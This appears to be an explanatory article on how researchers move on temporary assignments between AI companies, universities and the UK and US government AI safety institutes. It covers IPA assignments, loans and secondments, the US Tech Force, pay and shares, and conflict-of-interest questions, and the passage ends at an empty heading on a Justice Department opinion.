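# Secondments and temporary assignments between AI companies, universities and government AI safety institutes

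## What temporary assignments are and why AI safety institutes use them

A temporary assignment moves a researcher into another institution for a fixed period, usually with a job to return to. In 2024 Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, took leave to spend nine months at the US AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Department of Commerce that tested advanced AI models. He joined as senior adviser and led the institute's dealings with civil society organisations. Stanford Impact Labs' *Rob Reich and Gabriel Weintraub Take Leave from Stanford to Advise Governments* explains that the leave, which the Department of Commerce described as "public service leave", came through a university programme for faculty who want to work inside a host organisation. Reich then went back to Stanford, where, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Rob Reich*, he is a professor and co-directs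 the AI Governance Lab.

Adam Russell, who ran the AI division of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI), joined the same office as Chief Vision Officer. ISI's *Adam Russell* lists his route as an "IPA", short for the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. A university leave and an IPA assignment are legally separate arrangements, and the difference affects who employs a person, who funds the salary and which ethics rules apply.

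### The main routes

The home employer is the organisation a person comes from and normally returns to. The host is the organisation where they work during the assignment.

In a secondment, a person works for a host organisation but remains employed by their home organisation, under an agreement between the two. A loan is the British civil service's internal version, in which one department lends an official to another. In a 2024 advert for a senior research scientist, the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) said it would take civil servants only on loan and staff of certain accredited public bodies only on secondment. Anyone applying for a loan first needed their home department's consent. The two departments and the official would then agree the terms, including the grade to which the official would return.

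An IPA assignment is a temporary move into or out of a US federal agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Congress meant the Act mainly to strengthen state and local government, but within about five years federal agencies were using it to fill their own posts. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a legal study of the practice, places people who join agencies this way somewhere between employees and contractors. They keep their jobs with their home employer and may keep the same level of pay, which can be far above a government salary. The government treats them as federal employees for most purposes, including ethics law.

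A leave of absence is a break from a job, usually unpaid, with an understanding that the person may return. It covers only the person's relationship with their home employer, so they still need a legal arrangement with the host. One option is a fixed-term appointment, in which the host hires the person directly until a set date. A fixed-term appointee need not be on leave from another job, and many people resign from their previous job instead.

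Visiting posts are a looser group of fellowships and visiting positions, in which a third organisation may select and support the person. For example, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, sought researchers in its *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) to spend 12 months as its fellows while working in a team at a government department. Their projects were to include AI assistants that handle sensitive documents entirely on government systems.

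In 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised one job, for 12 to 24 months, that could be filled as a fixed-term post, a temporary post without the usual open competition, a loan or a secondment. Two people could therefore have done the same work there on quite different terms. The table gives the usual answers to four questions about how these arrangements differ, though individual agreements vary.

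| Route | Who employs the person? | Who pays? | Who directs the work? | Where does the person go afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Home employer | Home employer, sometimes with repayment by the host | Host | Back to the home employer |
| Loan (UK) | The civil service throughout | Home or host department, as they agree | Host department | Back to the home department, at an agreed grade |
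| IPA assignment into a US agency | Home employer, though the government treats the person as federal staff for most purposes | Home employer, agency or both, as they agree | Host agency | Back to the home employer |
| Leave of absence | Home employer keeps the job open; the host may also employ the person | Usually the host, because most leave is unpaid | Host | Back to the home employer, if the person chooses |
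| Fixed-term appointment | Host | Host | Host | Anywhere, unless the person is also on leave |
| Visiting post | Fellowship body, home employer or host | Fellowship body, home employer or host | Usually the host team | Back to the home employer, or to a new job |

The host directs the work on nearly every route, so an organisation chart shows little about a person's other ties. Someone other than the home employer or the host can also pay for the assignment. Cui and colleagues cite a 2022 Politico report that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. In response, Senator Chuck Grassley reviewed IPA assignments across the federal government, concerned that labour paid for by outside bodies could create conflicts of interest.

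### The UK institute and the US center

The UK institute started in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. It tests leading AI models before and after release. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out four areas for the early tests: help a model could give people planning cyberattacks or weapons, harm to society, weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models. Its staff found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute puts its funding at £66 million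 a year and its technical staff at more than 100. It developed within DSIT, which the government merged with the business department in July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). The institute's website still listed DSIT as its parent at the end of November, when its directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

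The US center grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and opened as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center leads unclassified tests of whether models add to cyber, biological or chemical dangers, and assesses foreign models for hidden weaknesses. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* also calls it industry's main government contact for testing. Its budget is $10 million a year, about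 one-eighth of the UK institute's, and in November 2026 it had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### What each side wants

Both institutes need people who know from practice how developers build and test the most advanced models, and most such people work for the developers. In Stanford Impact Labs' interview *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor*, Reich argued that officials had had little chance to learn about the technology from the inside because venture capital and private companies had produced it outside government. DSIT had similarly said a year earlier that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that most of this work went on inside the leading AI companies, and that no government could check the results. Yet some tests need a government because they draw on very sensitive national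 security knowledge. An institute therefore has to combine that knowledge with the developers' expertise, and the quickest way is to hire or borrow a specialist from outside.

Pay makes it harder for government institutes to hire researchers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* advert offers between £85,000 and £135,000. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with attracting top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector. In the United States, White House officials told reporters in 2023 that staffing was among the biggest obstacles to carrying out Biden's AI order. Temporary assignments reduce the pay problem because on some routes the home employer keeps paying the researcher, and on others the researcher accepts a lower salary for only a year or two. Cui and colleagues defend the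 IPA on these grounds. They write that for some agencies "the alternative to governing by assignment is not governing at all", although they think permanent hiring reform would be better.

In return, the AI Security Institute promises recruits early access to several developers' models, ample computing power and research "without product pressure". Few companies could match that access, because their researchers do not normally see rivals' unreleased work.

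The companies control the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK institute has no legal power to demand access and depends on the developers' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to keep new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. The US center also works through voluntary agreements. Even full access to a model leaves out much of what its makers know, such as which weaknesses appeared in training and which tests gave misleading results, and the best way to share some of that knowledge is to send a person who has it.

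Companies' reasons for releasing such a person are harder to document. The UK institute says developers keep cooperating because its tests are rigorous and reproducible, though it has an interest in saying so. Companies do have reasons to want competent testers in government. DSIT noted in 2023 that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what firms can tell one another, and it proposed the institute as a trusted go-between. OpenAI has pressed US policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company that sends someone may also hope to learn how officials think or to gain a sympathetic contact among them. Critics suspect the latter motive, which a company would be unlikely to disclose.

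Academics take these assignments for access and influence. Reich said that after 25 years at Stanford he understood the "levers of influence and power" that a university has over technology, and he wanted to learn what levers government has. Stanford expected to benefit too. Stanford Impact Labs runs such placements on the theory that scholars do more useful research once they have seen what policymakers need.

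### The tester with a stake

These motives lead to the central difficulty that the person best able to test a developer's model may own shares in that developer or have a job to return to there.

Shares matter because AI companies pay many of their staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares on later dates, or "vest", if the employee meets certain conditions. An employee with unvested units gains when the company's value rises and can lose the units by leaving too soon. A researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A colleague who went to a government institute on leave, with units still vesting, would still gain from a higher valuation.

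The strength of a person's tie to an AI developer depends on the type of assignment. Someone on secondment from a developer would draw a salary from the company whose model was being tested. Someone on unpaid leave gets no salary but can still expect to return, and may still own shares. A fixed-term appointee who has resigned has no promised job, but may still own shares or hope to be rehired. Selling the shares removes that financial interest, but not a salary or the prospect of going back.

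A tester's bias can matter even though the institutes do not approve products. DSIT stated at the outset that the UK institute was not a regulator and would take no responsibility for release decisions, so a lenient tester there cannot approve a dangerous model for release. But governments and companies act on the findings, and the US center now has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Testing also requires judgement at every stage, including which dangers to look for, how long to keep trying to break a safeguard, and how alarming to make the summary. A bias in any of these judgements would be hard for outsiders, and even the tester, to spot.

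Information can leak in the other direction too. A person on assignment from one developer may see competitors' unreleased models and then return to that developer. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, raised this worry in September 2026 about a part-time public role, after Matt Clifford took a senior job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations, "intentional or otherwise". She also asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal, which means staying out of any matter in which one has, or may seem to have, a personal interest. The question is more pressing for a model tester than for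 the chair of a funding body, because a tester recused from the home employer's models can't do the work he or she knows best.

Barring everyone with company ties would avoid these problems, but it would also exclude people whose experience the institutes need. The UK institute's senior ranks have included Jade Leung, who led the governance team at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the US center, but replaced him during onboarding. Universities can supply people with no developer to return to, such as Reich. But he went to Washington to advise and bring in outside voices, and an institute that has to find the flaws in an unreleased model also needs people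 who have built models.

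## Assignments under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a university researcher can work on assignment in a US federal agency for up to four years. The agency, the researcher and the home employer sign an agreement on the work, the dates and how to divide the cost. Agencies have filled several senior AI posts this way. AI companies cannot use the Act, because it covers only governments, universities and certain other organisations, most of them nonprofit.

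Congress set the framework in sections 3371 to 3376 of title 5 of the United States Code. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, supplies the details in guidance and in a regulation, part 334 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations. OPM's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) explains the regulation in plain language.

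### Who can take part

Assignments can run between a federal agency and a state or local government, a Native American tribal government, a university or an "other organization". The U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States* defines the last group narrowly. It includes bodies that represent state or local governments, associations of state or local officials, and federally funded research and development centers, which do long-term research for the government. A nonprofit also qualifies if one of its principal functions is to provide research, advice, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management.

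An ordinary company fits none of these descriptions, so Google or Anthropic could not lend an agency a researcher under the Act, even free of charge. A company may help to run one of the research centers, which Cui and colleagues describe as partnerships between the government and universities or corporations, but the assignee has to come from the center's own staff. A nonprofit that tests AI models could qualify if serving governments were among its main functions.

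The agency that wants the assignee decides whether an "other organization" is eligible. It examines the organisation's articles of incorporation, bylaws and the tax authority's letter confirming its nonprofit status. OPM's current guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, makes one agency's certification permanent and allows other agencies to rely on it.

The person must have worked for the home employer for at least 90 days in a career position. This excludes students with research or teaching assistantships, including many of the doctoral students who do hands-on AI research at universities. A company researcher who resigned to take a permanent university post could in principle go on assignment after 90 days in that post.

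### The agreement

The host agency does not have to advertise assignments. *Personnel Mobility Program*, a 2022 review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined 53 agreements at four agencies and found that the agencies mostly chose people through existing collaborations or professional contacts. Officials at all four said this was quicker than hiring an employee or a contractor, but it also favours researchers whom officials already know.

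The agency then has to justify the assignment. The work must concern and benefit both organisations. OPM's guidance rules out assignments made to suit an employee's personal wishes, to avoid an awkward personnel decision or to get round a limit on staff numbers.

Next comes a written agreement, which the agency, the home employer and the assignee must all approve. OPM expects it to cover:

- the assignee's duties, supervisor and place of work;
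- the goals of the assignment and the benefit to each organisation;
- pay, leave, travel and the division of costs;
- the federal conflict-of-interest laws that apply;
- the assignee's right to return to the old job, or to one with comparable pay, duties and seniority.

The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a federal team that tests whether government programmes work, describes its paperwork for these assignments in its *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Toolkit* (2024). The office sends the home employer a standard form with most of the assignment details filled in. The employer adds the person's current job, salary and benefits, signs the form and sends it back. No central body has to approve it.

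An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency head may extend it by up to two more. After four continuous years, the assignee must return to the home employer for at least 12 months before starting another assignment. Assignments less than 60 days apart count as continuous. The work can be full-time, part-time or occasional, and assignees at the Office of Evaluation Sciences have spent between 5% and 100% of their time on assignment.

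Either organisation can end the assignment at any time, preferably with 30 days' notice. It also ends at once if the assignee stops working for the home employer. A professor who left a university for an AI start-up halfway through an assignment would lose the government role. GAO found that several assignments in its sample had ended because the assignee resigned or retired from the home employer. OPM tells agencies not to offer assignees permanent jobs, since Congress did not intend the programme as a way to change careers.

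### Detail or appointment

An agency can bring someone in by "appointment" or by "detail". The U.S. Code sets out both options in *Assignments of employees from State or local governments* and applies them equally to staff from universities and other eligible organisations.

An appointment makes the assignee a temporary federal employee without the usual competition for the post. The agency pays the assignee the federal rate for the job and cannot reimburse the home employer for the assignee's salary.

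An assignee on detail stays on the home employer's payroll and keeps that employer's health insurance, pension and leave. If the federal rate for the work is higher than the assignee's normal pay, the agency pays the difference.

Agencies overwhelmingly choose details, and the four that GAO reviewed used only details. A detail lets a well-paid professor keep a salary above the federal scale. Cui and colleagues also cite a 1974 ruling that a state employee on detail did not count towards the host agency's staffing ceiling. An agency that has reached its ceiling therefore has a reason to prefer a detail, although OPM's guidance forbids using the programme to avoid these ceilings.

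### Federal staff who go out

The Act also lets federal employees work elsewhere, so a scientist at the US center could spend a year at a university, but not at an AI company. The employee goes on detail or on leave without pay, and remains on the agency's staff either way.

Federal employees assigned outside the federal government must agree to work in the civil service afterwards for as long as they were away. Anyone who breaks this agreement without good reason must repay the costs of the assignment, apart from salary, as a debt to the United States.

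Assignees from outside owe no such service. But if the agency pays their relocation costs or a living allowance, they must stay for a year or the full assignment, whichever is shorter, or repay the money.

### Who pays

On a detail, the home employer pays the assignee as usual and the agency reimburses all, some or none of the cost. The two organisations negotiate the split. OPM advises that the one that benefits more should pay more, unless it can't afford to.

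An invented example shows the arithmetic. A professor costs a university $234,000 a year in salary and benefits. She works half-time for a federal agency for one year, so her government work accounts for half of that sum, or $117,000. The agency agrees to pay 70% of it:

- the agency pays 70% of $117,000, which is $81,900;
- the university pays the remaining 30%, which is $35,100.

The university also pays the whole $117,000 for the half of her time she spends on campus. Her income does not change.

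GAO found that the four agencies most often reimbursed all or most of an assignee's salary, benefits and travel. The Department of Energy asks home employers to pay at least 15% of the cost, and seven of the nine in GAO's sample did so, which saved the department about $33,000 per assignment. NASA set a similar target of 10% in 2008 but dropped it two years later because most of its partner universities had no money for it.

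Some agencies also limit the salary they will reimburse. In 2020 the limit was $219,200 at the Army and the Department of Energy, and $181,500 at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. All three could make exceptions. DARPA exceeded its limit in two of the 11 agreements that GAO examined, and its officials argued that the loss of candidates could harm national security. These limits would matter for AI specialists with unusually high university salaries.

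Assignees can still cost the government less than contractors. The Office of Evaluation Sciences told Cui and colleagues that it reimbursed up to $175,000 a year for a senior academic, or about $88 an hour, while contractors charged an average of $239 an hour for similar work. The comparison probably overstates the savings, because a contractor's rate normally includes overheads that the host agency has to cover itself for an assignee.

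It is difficult to judge which side benefits more, and agencies have sometimes got it wrong. GAO's *Review of Selected Agencies' Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignments* (1983) examined 436 assignments in four departments and agencies, including the Department of Commerce, now the US center's parent. GAO judged the cost-sharing inappropriate in 66 of them, or about 15%. In 20 of these, the agency had paid more than its benefit justified. The other 46 were questionable because they did not fit the Act or OPM's rules.

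The Act also allows an agency to pay nothing. For instance, a university may cover the full cost because the academic is on sabbatical. This flexibility also allowed the disputed posts that Eric Schmidt helped to fund.

### From helping the states to staffing Washington

The Act originally focused on state and local governments because Congress had created many social programmes for them to run in the 1960s and worried that they lacked capable managers. Federal grants to these governments rose from $11 billion in 1965 to $77.9 billion in 1978. The Act paid for training and better personnel systems, and it let federal experts work in state and local governments.

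In the early years, most assignees were federal staff who went to work outside the federal government. Cui and colleagues describe some who designed pollution controls, trained legislators and built bridges, and one who served as a county's first chief executive. Wyoming held an official IPA Day in 1974 to mark the programme's contribution.

The main direction of assignments reversed after 1975, as federal agencies began to bring in academics. By the late 1980s, nearly nine in ten incoming assignees were academics. Congress ended the Act's grants in 1981, leaving temporary assignments as its main surviving part. Congress also extended eligibility to tribes in 1975, certain nonprofits in 1978 and federally funded research centers in 1994.

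Some agencies kept to the original purpose for longer. Between 1984 and 1988, the Environmental Protection Agency had 231 exchanges with state and local governments, and in 205 of them it sent its own staff out. In the three years to May 2019, it had 18 assignees in total. About 1,386 agreements were in force across the government in the 2000 fiscal year, not counting a special scheme for tribal health services, and 82% of them brought people into federal agencies.

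In 1977, a task force under President Carter reported complaints that agencies were using the Act to avoid staffing limits and to hire through a "buddy-buddy system". The task force still sided with the agencies, and wrote that a manager who got better results this way "should be commended".

GAO's 1989 report, *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970: Intergovernmental Purpose No Longer Emphasized*, suggested that Congress clarify the programme's purpose and consider requiring regular reports on its costs and results. Congress did neither. GAO also urged OPM to track agreements properly, and OPM set up a system to do so. In 1997, however, OPM stopped requiring agencies to submit their agreements, and the government lost its main way of knowing how many assignments there were.

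### What agencies use assignments for

*Governing by Assignment*, by Cui and three Stanford colleagues, is the fullest account of the modern practice. The four interviewed current and former officials, read agencies' internal rules, analysed the relevant constitutional law, and compiled a sample of 175 assignees from news reports and freedom-of-information requests. The sample helps show what assignees do, but it can't show how common each use is, because who is in it depends on which agencies received requests and which appointments made the news. The four are also sympathetic to the practice, and Stanford lends people to the government.

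They divide assignments into federal agencies into three groups.

Some agencies use assignees to fill ordinary posts year after year. The National Science Foundation is the best-known case, and nearly one in eight of its staff were on IPA assignments in 2022. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy made 32 IPA assignments between January 2021 and August 2022, many from nonprofits and research centers. Assignees can also get a new office running before it has a proper budget, as they did for President Obama's behavioural science team, which at first had no other staff.

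Cui and colleagues write, citing a 2015 report, that about half of DARPA's staff were on rotation through the IPA. That figure looks doubtful, because DARPA told GAO that only 33 people began IPA assignments there from 2016 to 2020. The earlier figure may include people on other kinds of temporary appointment.

**Leadership.** An administration can also appoint an assignee to a leadership position. Under President Biden, assignees included the chief economist of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and, for a few months, the head of its Civil Rights Division. Lynne Parker held an IPA assignment as deputy chief technology officer at the White House while serving as National AI Director. Parker issued recommendations on strengthening AI research in the United States and contributed to the national plan for federal AI research. The Department of Veterans Affairs seems to have recruited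 its first director of AI in the same way, although Cui and colleagues infer this from the fact that the director remained a professor.

**Projects.** Other assignees come for a single project, often part-time. Academics have joined the tax authority to study its data, and one professor advised the Army Corps of Engineers on camouflage as needed. The study also includes a DARPA assignee who managed voice recognition research in this group. GAO describes that assignment more broadly, as running AI programmes, and DARPA credited it with major advances in voice recognition for security and public use.

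An AI testing institute could use assignments under the Act to bring in a professor of computer security for a few months to attack one model's safeguards, to keep a rotating group of academics on its permanent testing teams, or to borrow a director, which would carry the greatest legal risk of the three.

### Constitutional questions

Cui and colleagues consider three constitutional objections to these assignments.

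Federal policy reserves "inherently governmental functions" for federal employees, including deciding an agency's policy, choosing who receives grants and directing federal staff. The rule mainly restrains contractors, and it is unclear whether it also covers an assignee on detail, who is a federal employee for some purposes but not others. Cui and colleagues think it does not, because assignees are bound by ethics law and have no contract to renew. The Defense Department's inspector general took the stricter view in the 1990s that it does. An agency can avoid the problem by having a federal supervisor make the final decision. For example, an assignee could test a model and recommend a conclusion for a permanent official to approve.

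A more serious objection comes from the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs the appointment of "officers of the United States." The Supreme Court explained in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) that a person is an officer if they hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority under federal law. Most assignees fail the first test because their job exists only under the agreement and ends with it. A visiting researcher who writes technical reports would probably fail both tests.

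An assignee who fills an existing senior post and can make decisions that bind the government, however, may be an "inferior officer", whom the head of a department can appoint. Many departments have delegated approval of IPA assignments to junior officials. The Interior Department lets its bureaus approve their own, and one of them, the US Geological Survey, lets office chiefs and other managers do so. If an assignee approved at that level turned out to be an officer, the appointment would probably be invalid.

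The president must nominate the most senior officials, and the Senate must confirm them. Cui and colleagues found no assignee in such a post. The assignee who ran the Civil Rights Division came close, but was its principal deputy, could not use the title "acting" head and lacked authority to approve certain prosecutions.

The last objection rests on the constitutional rule that agencies may spend only what Congress has appropriated. An assignee whose university pays the full salary does government work without any appropriation for it. A federal appeals court read the rule broadly when it struck down the funding of a consumer protection agency. Cui and colleagues, writing soon afterwards, warned that the same reasoning might threaten some IPA assignments, but they expected the Supreme Court to reject it. The Court did so in May 2024, which removed the most immediate danger.

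### Proposed reforms

Cui and colleagues want agencies to use the IPA more, but with closer control over the most powerful assignees. They recommend that department heads personally approve anyone who might count as an officer. They would not require this approval for data scientists and other specialists, because the delay would remove the programme's main advantage.

They also want OPM to publish yearly figures on the number of assignees and the average division of costs. For senior assignees, OPM would also publish names, home employers and pay arrangements. This proposal would do the most to show who is working inside an AI institute and who is paying them.

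Their other ideas would make assignments easier to arrange. OPM and the federal ethics office could issue a joint rule confirming that part-time assignments are lawful, since some agencies wrongly believe that an assignee can have no dealings with the home employer. The General Services Administration, which provides shared services to other agencies, could match academics with projects across the government. Academics could also help agencies judge contractors' claims, particularly in AI, where officials may struggle to tell a sound product from a worthless one. The authors admit that central rules might disrupt arrangements that already work or add layers of review.

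### The 2022 audit

GAO's 2022 review gives the best recent figures, but it covers only the Defense and Energy departments, the General Services Administration and NASA. GAO chose these agencies because they seemed likely to use the programme often. Its sample of 53 agreements was not random, and the Defense Department could not supply figures for all its branches. The table shows GAO's counts of people who began assignments in fiscal years 2016 to 2020.

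| Agency | Came in | Went out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Army | 174 | 1 |
| General Services Administration | 92 | 29 |
| Navy | 84 | 0 |
| Department of Energy | 70 | 1 |
| NASA | 54 | 10 |
| DARPA | 33 | 0 |
| Air Force | 12 | 0 |
| **Total** | **519** | **41** |

Even at these agencies, assignees made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce in any year. Officials said many of their colleagues had never heard of the programme. Some candidates turned down assignments because of restrictions on what they could do afterwards. Agencies rarely sent out their own staff because they could not spare them for so long.

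GAO also found confusion about whether an assignee could manage federal employees. OPM's written guidance allowed this, but its officials usually privately advised agencies not to let assignees assess staff performance. NASA let assignees in supervisory posts assess and reward their staff, while the General Services Administration did not let assignees supervise at all. DARPA valued the power to supervise because some of its assignees led large research projects.

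Assignees were evaluated less formally than permanent staff. Each had a federal supervisor, but none of the four agencies gave people on detail a formal performance review, and the law did not require one. DARPA relied on weekly feedback instead.

GAO found that the Department of Energy reported 53 incoming assignees between October 2015 and June 2019, but OPM's central personnel database showed only one. Agencies had to report appointments to the database but not assignees on detail, and they were using only details. OPM officials cited the low numbers in the database as a reason not to review the programme.

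OPM carried out one of GAO's two recommendations in July 2022, when it changed its guidance on supervision. An assignee may now lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but may not give annual ratings, discipline staff or reward them. A visiting professor could therefore run a team of model testers day to day, while a federal manager handled their appraisals.

OPM rejected the other recommendation, to collect complete figures on people on detail. It argued that reporting would burden agencies and might discourage them from using the programme. GAO replied that OPM could ask for the numbers at regular intervals, as GAO had done with little trouble. GAO recorded no change as of May 2024.

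### Has the US center used the Act?

The US center has used the Act at least once, when Adam Russell joined it from the University of Southern California. This was an ordinary use of the Act, since the university qualifies as an institution of higher education. It is less clear whether the Act covered Rob Reich, because being on leave from Stanford does not establish which federal authority Reich worked under.

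The total number of assignees at the center is unknown. GAO's figures end before the center opened and leave out the Commerce Department, and none of the AI examples in *Governing by Assignment* comes from the center. If the center's other assignees came on detail, as is usual, OPM's database would probably have missed them. The assignment agreements would show who came, from where and who paid, but the center has no general duty to publish them. An outsider would normally have to file a freedom-of-information request to see them.

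## Company employees on leave in the US government

An AI company can give its staff unpaid leave to take a temporary job at a federal agency, but it cannot lend them to the agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The agency hires the person directly, pays them a government salary and directs their work, while the company keeps their old job open. Since December 2025 the main programme for these moves has been the US Tech Force, run by the Office of Personnel Management. A Justice Department opinion of March 2026 made the moves more attractive by letting staff keep receiving shares from their company while they work for the government.

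### Earlier exchange schemes

Companies have sent people into government for decades. In 1976 the Justice Department advised on what a company could give an employee who spent a year as a White House Fellow. Ten years later it considered an Executive Exchange Program, in which companies would nominate employees and keep paying them during a year in government. Participants would draw no federal salary and would count as "special government employees", a group exempt from the ban on outside pay. The E-Government Act of 2002 let agencies and companies lend each other information technology staff, but the authority to start new exchanges lapsed after five years. Congress later gave the Defense Department its own exchange.

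Other schemes hired technologists outright for a few years. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) lists the US Digital Service, which began under President Obama, and the US Digital Corps, which the Biden administration created for people early in their careers. The Digital Corps took only 70 fellows in 2024, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, a legal analysis of the new programme. President Trump turned the Digital Service into the home of DOGE, his cost-cutting drive, and his administration closed another technology team, 18F. By May 2026 the government had lost more than 16,500 IT workers since Trump's return to office, so the Tech Force partly replaces staff who had recently left.

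### How the Tech Force works

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced the Tech Force on 15 December 2025. OPM aimed to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies, mostly for two years, to modernise old computer systems and speed up the government's use of AI. Partner technology companies offer training and mentors, nominate employees for government service and agree to consider former participants for jobs.

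OPM named 29 partners at the launch, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Google Public Sector, which sells to governments. OPM later added nine more, among them Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and Cognition AI, which makes coding agents. Anthropic is not on either list.

The Department of Commerce's *Human Resources (HR) Bulletin #274, FY26* (2026) sets out the hiring procedure at the US center's parent department. Anyone can apply through a public track. Partner companies nominate people for a separate industry track, and nominees receive a link to a job advert that does not appear in searches of the government's jobs site. Applicants on both tracks take a standard technical test, and those who pass go through a résumé review and interviews. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) places successful applicants on lists that several agencies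 share, with preference for military veterans, and each part of the department chooses from them.

Before appointing an applicant from industry, officials also have to compare the proposed duties with the applicant's financial interests and decide whether the department can manage any conflict. An applicant whose main skill is building AI models might fail this check for a job in model testing but pass it easily for a job updating a payments system.

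The department then makes the appointment under Schedule A(r), a rule that lets agencies hire participants in fellowship and exchange programmes approved by OPM. Schedule A(r) jobs are exempt from the public notice that most federal vacancies require, although OPM has chosen to advertise these positions. An appointment lasts up to two years, and the department can extend it to up to four. It gives the person no right to a permanent job.

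Most participants enter at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the main federal pay scale. Like other federal employees, they can receive health insurance and other benefits, and their managers appraise their work. Most IPA assignees, by contrast, stay on a university's payroll. OPM can exempt Tech Force posts from the limits on staff numbers, an advantage for agencies that IPA assignments share.

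OPM screens the candidates, but each agency must fund those it hires. Most participants work in self-contained Tech Force teams, and others join existing units. According to LawAI, OPM told agencies that the teams should report directly to the agency head or someone the head chooses. This gives the teams support from the agency's leadership, but LawAI warns that it could also cut them off from the permanent staff who will have to maintain their work.

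### Recruits and managers

Most of the legal difficulty with the Tech Force concerns the experienced engineering managers who come from its partner companies to lead and mentor the recruits. OPM planned to bring in more than 100 of these managers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*. The recruits are a larger group of early-career engineers, data specialists and product managers, few of whom have a company job to return to.

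| | Early-career recruits | Company managers |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number | About 1,000 in the first cohort | More than 100 |
| Usual way in | Public application | Nomination by a partner company |
| Employer during the term | Federal agency | Federal agency, with the company job on hold |
| Salary | Government only | Government only |
| Unvested company shares | Usually none | Often substantial, and still vesting |
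| Afterwards | Apply for jobs in government or at companies | Return to the home employer |

The recruits earn between $150,000 and $200,000 a year, far more than most young federal employees. Digital Corps fellows in Washington started at $86,000. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the programme who doubted that the candidates had the experience usual for the GS-14 pay grade and wondered how their pay would affect colleagues' morale.

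A government salary is often a pay cut for the managers. Scott Kupor, the director of OPM and a former venture capitalist, told reporters at the launch that the managers would "effectively take a leave of absence" and would not have to sell their shares. In Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers*, he said their expected return to their old jobs would benefit both sides, because they would bring new skills back to their companies.

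The groups can overlap. A company can also nominate a junior engineer, and some nominees may resign instead of taking leave. Recruits who have never worked for an AI developer may still hope for a job at one of the partners, which have promised to consider such recruits.

### The ban on outside pay

A criminal statute, section 209 of title 18 of the United States Code, bars anyone from topping up a federal employee's salary. To be illegal, a payment must go to someone who works for the executive branch, be salary or a supplement to salary, come from a source other than the US government, and compensate the person for their government work. Both the payer and the recipient can face a fine or prison.

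Restricted stock units that vest during unpaid leave seemed to count as company pay for government work. Suppose a company promises an engineer shares that vest every three months for as long as she remains an employee. She is still formally an employee during unpaid leave, so her shares keep vesting even though she works only for the government. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the company is paying her for her federal service.

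The alternative was to make people give up their unvested shares or renegotiate the terms. Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, called this "an existential challenge" for the programme, because nearly everyone OPM wanted from the private sector had unvested shares. For a senior manager, the lost shares could be worth more than the government salary.

The Supreme Court had already warned against reading the law too broadly. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), it allowed lump-sum payments Boeing had made to executives about to join the government, because they were not yet federal employees when they received the money. The case did not settle how the law treats payments received during government service.

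### The Justice Department's opinion

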